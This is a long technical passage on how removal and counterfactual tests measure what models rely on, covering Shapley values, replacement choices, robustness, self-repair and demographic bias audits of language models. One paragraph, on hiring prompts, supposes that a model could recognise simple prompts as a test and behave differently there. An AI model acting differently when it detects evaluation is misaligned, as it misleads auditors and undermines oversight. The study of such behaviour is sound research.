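The scores now add up to 1, the total change in the output. The OR model's features no longer look unused, and the AND model's features no longer receive twice the available credit. Covert and colleagues think Shapley values give the most complete summary of a removal test. They point out that only Shapley values have all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total change, features that always contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

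However, the OR and AND models receive identical scores, so the Shapley values don't show whether one feature is enough. In both models the total is 1 and the features are interchangeable, so those properties require each feature to receive half. A model that outputs the average of a and b also gets these scores, and it loses half its output when either feature is removed.

The three models also differ in the effect of hiding both features minus the sum of the effects of hiding each one alone. This difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for the OR model, 1 − 2 = −1 for the AND model and 1 − 1 = 0 for the average. A positive difference means that the features can substitute for each other, and a negative one means that they depend on each other.

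Shapley values also shrink as more features repeat the same evidence. If a review contains ten words of praise and any one of them is enough for the classifier to output "positive", each word scores 0.1. A developer who ignores scores below 0.15 would discard all the evidence the classifier used.

### What stands in for an absent feature

The calculations above took v(S) for granted, but its value depends on what replaces the missing features. There are two main ways to choose the replacement values:

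independent replacement: draw the missing features from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are

conditional replacement: draw the missing features only from cases that match the known ones

In both cases, v(S) is the model's average output over many draws. Pasting in a patch from a random photograph is a form of independent replacement, while using a diffusion model to fill the gap to match its surroundings approximates conditional replacement. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the two methods give the same v(S) only when the features are independent of each other.

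A small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a bank's file records whether an applicant owns a home in two columns, x1 and x2, copied from different databases. The columns always agree, and half the applicants have a 1 in both. The model's output is simply x1, and it never reads x2. For a homeowner, the values of v(S) are:

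| Known columns | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, x1 gets a Shapley value of 1/2 and x2 gets 0. With conditional replacement, knowing x2 reveals x1, so x2 adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. x1 and x2 each get 1/4, so half the credit goes to x2, which the model doesn't read.

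Independent replacement gets this case right, even though it runs the model on impossible applicants, who own a home according to one column but not the other. This does no harm here because the model ignores x2. A second model, x1 + 10·(x1 − x2), gives the same output as the first for every real applicant, because x1 and x2 are always equal. For the impossible applicants, however, it outputs 11 or −10. Independent replacement includes these outputs in its average, so it gives x1 a score of 5.5 and x2 a score of −5. Conditional replacement still gives both columns 1/4. The linear model with the cancelling term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2 misled its testers in the same way.

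Conditional replacement has another drawback when a tester hides one feature at a time. If the tester hides x1 from the model that reads only x1 and fills the gap to match x2, the fill is always correct. The output therefore doesn't change, and the test shows no effect for the only feature the model uses. This result comes entirely from the duplication in the data, since the model isn't an OR model. Independent replacement would have lowered the average output from 1 to 1/2.

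### Which replacement is right?

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting x1 by hand doesn't alter x2, even if the two always agree in real data, so the value that replaces x1 shouldn't depend on x2. The original justification for SHAP's scores relied on conditional replacement, and the program used independent replacement as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was correct and that researchers' attempts to improve it made it worse.

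They support this with experiments on linear models. In one, they repeatedly picked four measurements from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with a known answer. Independent replacement came closer. But the known answer was each feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly the formula for the independent Shapley value of a linear model. The experiment therefore shows that the software estimates that quantity well, but it can't show that a tester should want that quantity.

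Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue instead for conditional replacement. They object that independent replacement combines values from different cases and runs the model on inputs it wasn't trained to handle. For one experiment, they generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In ordinary points, all 20 values were near 0 or all were near 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five values were near the opposite number from the other 15. A standard outlier detector found every outlier. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features got the five highest scores. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong with very little noise in the data, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement produced far fewer errors.

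Here too, the definition of a correct answer favours one side. The first five features explain why the *point* is unusual, but if the detector relied heavily on the seventh feature, a high score for that feature would correctly describe the detector. Another result from the same experiment is harder to dismiss. When Frye and colleagues kept only the normal-looking features of an outlier and filled in the rest independently, the splicing itself created outliers, so the detector's outputs no longer resembled its outputs on real data.

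Independent replacement can also hide a dependence. If the other columns in a dataset reveal a person's sex, a developer can change a model to infer sex from them without using the sex column. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but its Shapley value for sex, computed with independent replacement, was zero. The two networks had similar conditional Shapley values. The high agreement alone is not strong evidence of a hidden bias, since the networks would also agree if sex had seldom determined the original predictions. Conditional values also cannot distinguish a deliberate proxy from an innocent correlation.

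Covert and colleagues also favour conditional replacement, but because it is consistent with the laws of probability. If v(S) is to be the probability of a class given only the features in S, those laws allow only one way to calculate it from the full model and the data distribution, which is to average the model's output over the values the missing features could take, given the known ones. This is the right calculation for someone who has seen part of an input and wants to know what the model would probably predict. But the model may not use every feature that would help that person guess.

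Frye and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently good model, conditional Shapley values depend only on how well the features predict the outcome. They checked this on a drug-use survey, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added on average. These averages matched the conditional scores for a single model that used all ten answers. So conditional scores can approximate what retraining measures about the data. A retraining test like ROAR would likewise find little loss after removing only one of two duplicate features.

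Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, as in their examples of the loan applicant and the biologist. They illustrate the difference with the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, where each feature averages 0 and equals 1 in the case being explained. Independent replacement gives scores of 1, 2 and 3. Conditional replacement gives the same scores if the features are independent, but splits credit between correlated features. If x2 and x3 are jointly normal with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, their scores become 2.4 and 2.6.

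The biologist can also spread the credit among correlated genes by fitting a different model. Chen and colleagues first used a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. When they switched to an elastic net, which keeps more of the group, the independent Shapley values found more of the relevant genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores had taken six hours on a laptop. But changing the model doesn't help someone who has to examine one already in use.

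Chen and colleagues' position fits the home-ownership example best. On ordinary applicants, a model that reads x1 and one that reads x2 give the same outputs, so the bank's present decisions can be predicted without knowing which model it has. The difference matters if one database later develops a fault. Conditional scores are the same for both models. Independent scores differ, but a large score may reflect only what the model does with impossible applicants, so the tester should also look at the outputs on the spliced inputs.

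### The cost of hiding features together

With either kind of replacement, a tester who worries about redundancy has to hide features in groups. There are d!/(k!·(d − k)!) groups of k features among d. The number grows quickly:

| Features | One at a time | Pairs | Triples | Every possible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 196 | 196 | 19,110 | 1,235,780 | about 10^59 |

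Jain and colleagues divided their photographs into 196 patches, and the last row applies to that number. Each entry is the number of model runs with one fixed fill. If the tester averages over 100 replacement values, testing the pairs alone takes 1.9 million runs. Testing pairs also misses threefold redundancy, in which any one of three features is enough. In the 17 to 2 election, no group of fewer than eight voters changes the result, and there are 24,310 ways to choose eight of the 17 majority voters.

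Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every possible set of patches, so programs estimate them from a random sample. One random order of 196 patches takes 197 runs, from the empty image to the complete one, and yields one reading for every patch. A thousand orders take just under 200,000 runs. The averages become more precise as the sample grows, but they still give an OR model and an AND model the same scores.

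Finding one group that matters takes far fewer runs than listing them all. The tester hides every feature, then restores them one at a time, hiding a feature again if restoring it brings the class back. This takes about one run per feature. If restoring a feature never counts against the class, the features still hidden at the end form a group whose removal changes the output, and every member is needed. In the election, this procedure would find eight decisive voters in 17 steps. With the OR model, it ends with both features hidden. With the AND model, it ends with only one hidden, and the tester has to repeat the procedure in a different order to find the other.

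A tester who already suspects a particular pair of features, such as the snout and ears, needs only four runs: one with the complete photograph, one with the snout hidden, one with the ears hidden and one with both hidden. The last run hides more of the photograph than the others, so the tester can compare it with a fifth run that hides two background patches of the same sizes.

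## When a robust model compensates for the edit

If the dog classifier uses the ears only when the snout has been removed, the test measures behavior that the edit caused and that doesn't occur on ordinary photographs.

This kind of compensation is a particular problem with robust models, whose outputs stay stable under a stated kind of edit. Robustness is usually useful, as when a classifier still recognises a dog behind a fence. But an output can stay stable for different reasons, and what a null result means depends on the reason.

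| Why the output stays steady | What a null result shows |
|---|---|
| The model infers the missing part from the rest of the input | The rest of the input predicts the feature well |
| The model trained on masked inputs | The model can reach the same answer from what is left, given the kind of gap it trained on |
| The model trained to give equal outputs on chosen counterfactual pairs | The training worked on pairs like these |

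In each case the model may still use the feature on every ordinary input.

### Filling the gap from context

Let x1 and x2 be two measurements with a correlation of 0.9, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The model's output is f = 2·x1, which does not depend on x2.

A tester sets x1 to 0 in many inputs. Each output changes by 2·x1, and these changes have a standard deviation of 2, which is a fair description of a model that doubles x1.

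Now give the model a fallback. Whenever x1 is blank, the model uses its best guess instead, which for these two measurements is 0.9·x2. Blanking x1 then changes the output by:

2·x1 − 2·(0.9·x2) = 2·(x1 − 0.9·x2)

If the correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of this change is 2·√(1 − ρ²), which is 0.87 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.28 when ρ = 0.99. If the test can't detect changes smaller than 0.5, x1 will look unused at the higher correlation, even though the output is still exactly 2·x1 whenever x1 is present.

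The arithmetic is the same as when a tester fills the gap with a value that fits the other features. A tester who fills the gap can choose a different value, but can't control a value that the model fills in internally. The tester can avoid this problem by replacing x1 with another ordinary value, so that the model has no gap to fill. Raising x1 by 1 raises the output by 2 at any correlation. However, at a correlation of 0.99 the difference between x1 and x2 has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so raising x1 by 1 creates a pair that will practically never have appeared in the model's training data. Raising it by 0.1 is safer and should still change the output by 0.2.

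The hiding test's result of 0.28 correctly measures how much the output would change if x1 went missing. An engineer needs that number to judge whether the system can cope without x1. This defense of the test resembles the case for conditional replacement. But 0.28 doesn't show what determines the output while x1 is available. Every applicant's score is then twice x1, even if x1 records something a bank must not consider. And if a fault adds 1 to x1 without blanking it, every score rises by 2.

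### Vision transformers with most of the picture hidden

In 2021, Muzammal Naseer and colleagues reported that vision transformers could still classify about 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly with 80% of each picture hidden at random. In a picture divided into 196 patches, that leaves 39 visible. Hiding one patch will seldom change such a model's answer, even if the model normally uses that patch, so we should expect a nearly blank occlusion map.

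The accuracy figure doesn't show why the models were so steady. They may have inferred the hidden parts from the visible ones, but some had also been trained on partly hidden images. The training recipe for DeiT, one of the transformers in the study, blanks out random rectangles in some of its images. Such training may not be essential, since the ordinary transformer that Jain and colleagues later tested handled missing regions without it.

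This robustness also depends on the mask and the model. Scattered gaps usually leave part of every large object visible, but one large rectangle may cover an object completely. The transformer that missed a visible tumour was not robust to black patches. A tester therefore can't infer robustness from the architecture and has to measure it for each model and kind of mask.

### What training on masked inputs teaches

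Counterfactual Training and MCal are both designed to give the original answer on masked inputs. This removes an artefact, but it also makes the output less sensitive to the loss of the feature itself. Sridhar and colleagues count lower sensitivity as a benefit and report that MCal made a brain-scan model more robust to the removal of features, which is useful to a doctor with an incomplete scan. But a tester who measures reliance by sensitivity would conclude that the model now relies less on those features, even though MCal does not change the network itself.

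Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the classifier gives the intact dog photograph a probability of 0.92 for "dog". Without the snout, the rest of the picture justifies 0.80, but the grey square itself lowers the probability further, to 0.40. The original fall of 0.52 then consists of 0.12 from lost evidence and 0.40 from the artefact. Ideal training would raise the masked probability to 0.80, leaving a fall of 0.12. If training went too far and raised it to 0.92, the snout would appear to contribute nothing.

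Keeping the original label on masked inputs doesn't always lead to that extreme. If the training set contains dogs, foxes and wolves that look alike without their snouts, the same visible evidence will come with different labels. The model then minimises its average error, as usually measured, by giving each class the probability that the visible evidence supports. It can still give a class more probability than that if it memorises the training pictures, or if the shape of the mask reveals the class.

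Even ideal training only brings the result to 0.87, the value in the correlation example, not to 2. Such training replaces a distorted answer with a correct answer to the question about missing inputs.

Whether removing the artefact justifies the loss of sensitivity depends on how large the artefact was. With black squares on ResNet-50, it was so large that the resulting maps were little better than random ones, which makes some loss of sensitivity acceptable. A careful rewrite of a sentence may introduce hardly any artefact, in which case the tester loses sensitivity for little benefit.

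Training on masked inputs can also change how a model handles complete ones. Suppose a linear model receives a blank x1 as 0, the same as a reading of 0, and its developer sets x1 to 0 in a random half of the training examples. The formula with the smallest squared error is then about 0.64·x1 + 1.51·x2. The table compares this model with the two earlier ones. The first three rows give the standard deviation of the change in output, and the last row gives the change itself.

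| Edit | 2·x1, with no fallback | 2·x1, filling a blank x1 with 0.9·x2 | 0.64·x1 + 1.51·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide x1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Hide x2 | 0 | 0 | 1.51 |
| Hide both | 2 | 2 | 2.11 |
| Raise x1 by 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |

Hiding x1 gives similar results for the last two models, even though they use x1 differently. The model that fills gaps still doubles x1 on every complete input. The retrained model has cut its reliance on x1 by about two thirds, which causes errors on complete inputs with a standard deviation of 0.66. Either raising x1 by 1 or hiding x2 distinguishes the two models.

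Hiding both measurements restores the full effect in the model that fills gaps, but it doesn't show which of the two the model normally uses. The tester can find out by hiding them in order. Hiding x2 first changes nothing, and hiding x1 afterwards changes the output by the full 2. The model therefore relies on x1 while everything is visible and uses x2 only as a backup.

Removing several features at once can work on real models too. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal lowered a classifier's confidence most, removing between 5% and 50% of the text. On SNLI, confidence fell by an average of 88 percentage points for ordinary classifiers and 86 for those trained on masked text. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the average falls were 38 and 24 points. For the mask-trained SNLI classifiers, removing words chosen by a weaker method, integrated gradients, lowered confidence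 by only 43 points, so the test still distinguished between the two selections. However, the words found by the search may include some that the classifier needs only when others are missing.

### Training for equal outputs

A developer can also train a model so that a particular edit makes no difference. This is sensible if the feature shouldn't matter, as with race in a request for cooking instructions. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as giving the same conclusions, advice, assumptions and tone in response to two prompts that differ only in a demographic description. The responses may still use different names and pronouns.

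Researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a person was black or white, or female or male. Following rules developed with experts, a language model labeled 1,737 pairs as ones where the difference should not affect the answer and 379 as ones where it should, such as when the user asks for notable female or male filmmakers. For the rest, the answer could change or stay the same.

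Demir and colleagues first trained a small language model on 10,000 prompts that didn't refer to people. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The language model became more helpful, but its answers to the paired prompts also differed more from each other.

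A perturbation test showed that the reward model was partly responsible. Demir and colleagues gave it identical responses and changed only the prompt. It scored the response higher under the "white" prompt in 69.0% of the race comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 73.8% of the gender comparisons. This kind of training compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so a constant preference for one prompt doesn't affect it. But the reward model also gave responses a small bonus under the prompt they had been written for, which encouraged the model being trained to tailor its answers to the group.

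Demir and colleagues tried four ways to counteract this. The most direct, Response Matching, penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on tests with a fixed set of answers but much worse on free-form responses, where the two answers started out similar and then drifted apart. In one example, a user asks how to reach a long-term savings goal. The answer to a white user gives general advice about budgeting and investment. The answer to a Black user also recommends Black-led financial institutions and churches, and adds that Black Americans are "underrepresented in retirement savings". The penalty can stabilise the single word choice that decides a yes-or-no answer, but a long answer involves hundreds of choices, and a small difference at any of them can change the text.

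The method that did best on free-form responses swaps the demographic words in one set of answers and compares the rewards of both sets under the same prompt. All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none kept it as low as it was before reinforcement learning.

The most worrying result for a tester is the one on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without any of the four methods looked unbiased on BBQ, while its free-form answers got worse on all four criteria that Demir and colleagues used. An auditor who ran only BBQ would have reported no bias.

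The scores for free-form answers are uncertain. Three language models judged the responses one at a time, and each had to infer how a response would read if the group were different. Their agreement beyond chance was only fair. The training pairs also named the group explicitly, and the program that swapped demographic words did not change personal names or indirect cues. Equal answers on these pairs would therefore not show that the model treats applicants called Emily and Lakisha alike.

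### Race as a label and race as a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared stated race with dialect, an indirect cue. They gave 12 language models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. One text says "I be so happy" where its counterpart says "I am so happy". In a separate test, they asked the models about African Americans directly. Both tests used adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, on Americans' racial stereotypes.

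GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models in the study trained on human feedback (people's ratings of model responses). Their strongest associations with African Americans were all positive, but those with African American English were all negative. Across the 12 models, the jobs least associated with the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, and those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. In a hypothetical murder case, the models also chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

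An auditor who changed only the stated race might have concluded that GPT-4 had no prejudice against African Americans, or even favoured them. Hofmann and colleagues think that human feedback taught the models to hide a prejudice that remains at a deeper level. They also used Appalachian English and text with added noise to test whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard text could explain the results, but neither explanation was adequate.

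However, their two main tests differ in more than the cue, since one is about a whole group and the other is about the writer of a particular text. Dialect can also suggest a writer's region, schooling or formality. The results are strong evidence that steadiness under one cue doesn't carry over to another, but weaker evidence that the models infer race from the dialect and then respond to race.

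*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that the format of the question also matters. Three models rated 2,019 tweets in African American English, and a standard English version of each, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each version on its own, the standard versions generally got better ratings, but many of the differences were small. The differences grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, they were 52% larger on average, relative to how much they varied from pair to pair.

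Kondapally and colleagues also added labels that named the dialect. With the labels, two of the three models became more biased in side-by-side ratings, but two were less biased when they rated each tweet alone. Kondapally and colleagues nonetheless say in their discussion that labels intensify bias across all models and traits, and they present the side-by-side result as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, whereas these labels name a dialect and accompany text already written in it. A model could respond favorably to one and unfavorably to the other.

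Kondapally and colleagues then trained one of the models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version when rated on its own. In separate ratings, the differences shrank for about half the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In side-by-side ratings, they shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The tweets came from the same collection, so switching to side-by-side ratings was enough to undo much of the benefit.

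In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a similar weakness in hiring decisions. In simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to eliminate racial and gender bias. But when they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. When bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, so the extra context hadn't simply uncovered the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues describe. A model that recognised the simple prompts as a test could behave this way, but the added details may also have changed how it weighed the candidates.

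Karvonen and Marks also removed the directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender. This reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every case, and usually to below 1%. It held up better than an instruction, perhaps because it applies to more than one wording of a prompt.

### Self-repair after an internal part is removed

Networks can also appear to compensate when a researcher disables part of the network instead of part of the input. This analogy helps clarify what compensation could mean, but it isn't evidence that a classifier compensates for a hidden snout.

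McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer, a part of the network that carries information between words, by replacing its output with the output it had produced for a different prompt. They then compared how much the layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer with how much that score fell without the layer. The score should fall by at least the amount of the direct contribution, because disabling a layer can also disrupt the layers after it, but for most prompts and layers it fell by less.

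In examples from McGrath and colleagues, a later attention layer increased its contribution after they removed an earlier one. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads, although the repair was only partial. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, so it had not been trained to cope with such losses.

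Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and varied the signal in the one or two internal units that mattered most to the answer. They call the strength of this signal λ. It is 1 normally, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Between −1 and 1, the contribution E of a later unit roughly followed a straight line:

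E(λ) = own + γ·λ

"Own" is a constant, and the slope γ is the unit's fixed response to the signal. If γ is negative, the unit opposes the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two other strengths fairly well.

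Suppose a component adds 5·λ to the score of the right answer and a counterweight adds −3·λ, where λ is the strength of a signal. Normally λ is 1, so together they add 2. When a researcher removes the signal, the counterweight's contribution rises from −3 to 0, which looks like a repair even though the counterweight still follows the same rule. The total falls by 2, which is less than the component's direct contribution of 5 but correctly measures its net effect on ordinary inputs, where the counterweight is also active. If the total had fallen by 2 because a backup switched on only after the removal, that drop would understate the net effect as well.

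Ahmad and colleagues mainly tested one true-or-false task and chose the later units because their output was linked to words such as "true" and "false". They also found the pattern in seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an older model. They didn't test the model that McGrath and colleagues used, so some of that model's self-repair may still come from a backup that switches on.

A tester can vary the strength of the edit, for example by fading out the snout in ten steps and recording the probability at each one. If the probability suddenly recovered as the last traces of the snout disappeared, that would suggest the classifier had begun to treat the snout as missing and started relying on something else. A smooth curve wouldn't rule out such a switch, because a network could shift gradually from the snout to the ears.

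## Changing the description of a person

When the input describes a person, the tester can change one detail, such as an applicant's stated race, and see whether the model's decision changes. Social scientists tested employers this way for decades before anyone tested a language model. In a correspondence audit, they answer job advertisements with invented applications that differ in what they suggest about the applicant's race, sex or background.

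### Résumés with random names

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). They usually answered each advertisement with two stronger and two weaker résumés. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They picked the first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped any that people in Chicago didn't readily connect with the intended race, such as Maurice and Jerome.

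Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. About eight extra years of experience would have raised the callback rate by the same amount. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American-sounding names.

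Using résumés avoids two problems that critics pointed out in earlier studies, which sent matched pairs of actors to interviews. Two people always differ in many ways, even when researchers match their height, dialect and clothes closely, and the actors knew what the study was about.

However, no employer saw the same résumé under two names, so the experiment shows an average effect and can't identify which employers responded to the names. In 88% of cases the employer treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. With a model, a tester can run the same résumé under both names, as many times as they like.

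### The same test on software

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) ran an early version of this test on classifiers in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. They took 4,000 online comments containing "he", "she" or a related pronoun and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. They then ran one model that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 and another that scores sentiment from −1 to 1. The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69.

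For each comment, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores across all the names. The gap averaged a little over 0.10 for toxicity and between 0.36 and 0.42 for sentiment, depending on where the comments came from. They call the sentiment model much more sensitive, but its scale is twice as long. As a share of the scale, the gaps are about 11% for toxicity and 20% for sentiment. Testing more names could widen these gaps but not narrow them.

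They also compared which comments the model labelled toxic with the pronoun and which it labelled toxic with a name in its place. Of the comments labelled toxic in at least one version, between 10% and 40% were labelled toxic in only one, depending on the threshold for "toxic".

These results count as bias only if the name should make no difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that names sometimes should matter, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" express very different opinions.

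Tamkin and colleagues (2023) applied the test to decisions made by language models in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used a language model to help write 70 decision scenarios, on subjects such as insurance, with blanks for a person's age, race and gender. In some settings, Anthropic's early model Claude 2.0 was more likely to recommend a good outcome for women, non-binary people and non-white people, and less likely to do so for older people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal reduced these differences.

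The scoring treats "yes" as the good outcome in every scenario. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the scenarios and finds two where it isn't. One asks whether a telemarketing company should block a caller, and the other whether to suspend someone's account permanently. In those two, favouring a group is scored as discriminating against it. The effect on an average is small, since two reversed signs among 70 would turn a uniform advantage of 10 points into 9.4. But a tester who used only one of those scenarios would get the direction wrong. Human raters had checked only 29 of the 70.

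### Two clinical audits

In hospital triage, staff decide which patients need care most urgently. For *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), Aljohani, Ho and colleagues gave ten language models the records of 352 children's emergency visits. Each model rated the child's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then rated the same record again with one line added about, for example, the family's language, insurance or housing. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such details unless they changed the clinical urgency.

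Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its rating in 16% of all these comparisons. A version the researchers had trained further for triage did so in 5%, and two much larger models did so in about 41%. The table shows how some of the added lines changed the original Qwen2.5-7B's ratings.

| Line added to the record | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
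| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |

Adding a line saying that the family speaks English changed 19% of the ratings. The original record has no such line, so these percentages include the effect of adding any line at all. A test for bias should compare two versions of the same line. Aljohani and colleagues don't report how often the ratings differed between English speakers and families needing an interpreter, but they must have differed for at least 12% of records, because 17.0% became more urgent with one line and only 4.8% with the other.

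The effect also ran in a different direction from the disparities the audit was looking for. The child tended to seem more urgent when the family's circumstances were described as worse, so a homeless child would have moved up the queue.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) collected answers in November 2026 from 17 models in 24 configurations, with different settings, such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The models rated a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided about opioids. Each case came in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The versions either stated the patient's race and sex or gave a name. In 50 cases written by a clinician, the versions with names also kept pronouns that revealed the patient's sex.

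In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Changing the patient's race could not have changed those two models' answers, so Young and Matthews removed the rating and described the patient's behaviour instead.

They then compared every other identity with a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests across the study. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the data ruled out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. For opioids, differences of up to about 16 percentage points were still possible for some identities and models.

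Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction, applied separately within each configuration. All six appeared when the case stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher. Responses varied far more between configurations than between patients. Depending on the configuration, 6% to 93% of responses offered the White man a high dose.

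The models' decisions also varied between runs of the same prompt. When Ministral-3 answered a prompt twice with different random seeds, its decision about strong opioids differed in 16.0% of pairs. When the patient's name changed as well, the decision differed in 18.9%. Reporting only the 18.9% would make the model's ordinary inconsistency look like a response to the patient's name.

### What else a name says

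Young and Matthews used two names for each group on six cases they had written themselves. Gemma 3, one of the models, seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, mostly because of its ratings for one of the two White men, Greg Baker. The other identities scored 0.13 points higher than he did on average, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have suggested a bias against White men. The researchers didn't formally test the difference between the two names, and each name had only 30 responses, so the difference could be chance. The discrepancy is still a good reason to use more than one name for each group.

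Names can also be systematically related to other facts about a person. A first name may suggest someone's age, because names go in and out of fashion, and where they or their parents come from. The name Wei Zhang may suggest that a patient was born abroad, while Greg Baker probably doesn't.

Social class is the best-studied example. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up what share of mothers of babies with each name had finished high school. The average was 91.7% for the White-sounding names in their experiment, 61.0% for the African-American-sounding women's names, and 66.7% for the African-American-sounding men's names. Employers might therefore have been responding to class.

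To test this, they checked whether names whose bearers had better-educated mothers got more callbacks within each group, and found the opposite. Aisha had one of the highest figures for mothers' education among the African-American-sounding names, 77.2%, but a callback rate of only 2.2%. Latonya had the lowest, 31.3%, and a callback rate of 9.1%. A better address also didn't help applicants with African-American-sounding names more than the others, though it might have if employers had mainly been worried about their background.

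This is evidence against class as the whole explanation, but it isn't very strong. Each group had only eight or nine names, so a rank correlation would have to be around 0.7 to be statistically significant. Also, every White-sounding name had a higher figure for mothers' education than every African-American-sounding one, so the experiment contains no pair of names that differ in race but match in class.

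### Different cues, different conclusions

An auditor can also state a person's race or, as Hofmann and colleagues did, suggest it through dialect. If these cues only conveyed the person's group to the model, they should all have the same effect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts.

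The prompts asked for advice of three kinds: whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. Tonneau and colleagues chose questions where the user's race and gender shouldn't affect the answer. They then signalled the user's race in four ways:

- a note in the model's memory with a first name, taken from one of three published lists
- a translation of the request into African American English
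- an earlier conversation between a language model and a real person of that group
- a note in the model's memory that states the group, such as "User is a Black male"

The first name, the conversation and the note could also signal gender. Three models answered: LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far adding a cue moved the average answer. They then checked whether two cues for the same group moved the answers to the same prompts in the same direction, using a correlation that would be 1 if the patterns matched perfectly. For Black users, the correlation was about 0.99 between names from different lists and about 0.84 between names and explicit labels. Compared with the other kinds of cue, earlier conversations had a correlation of about 0.7 and dialect only about 0.49.

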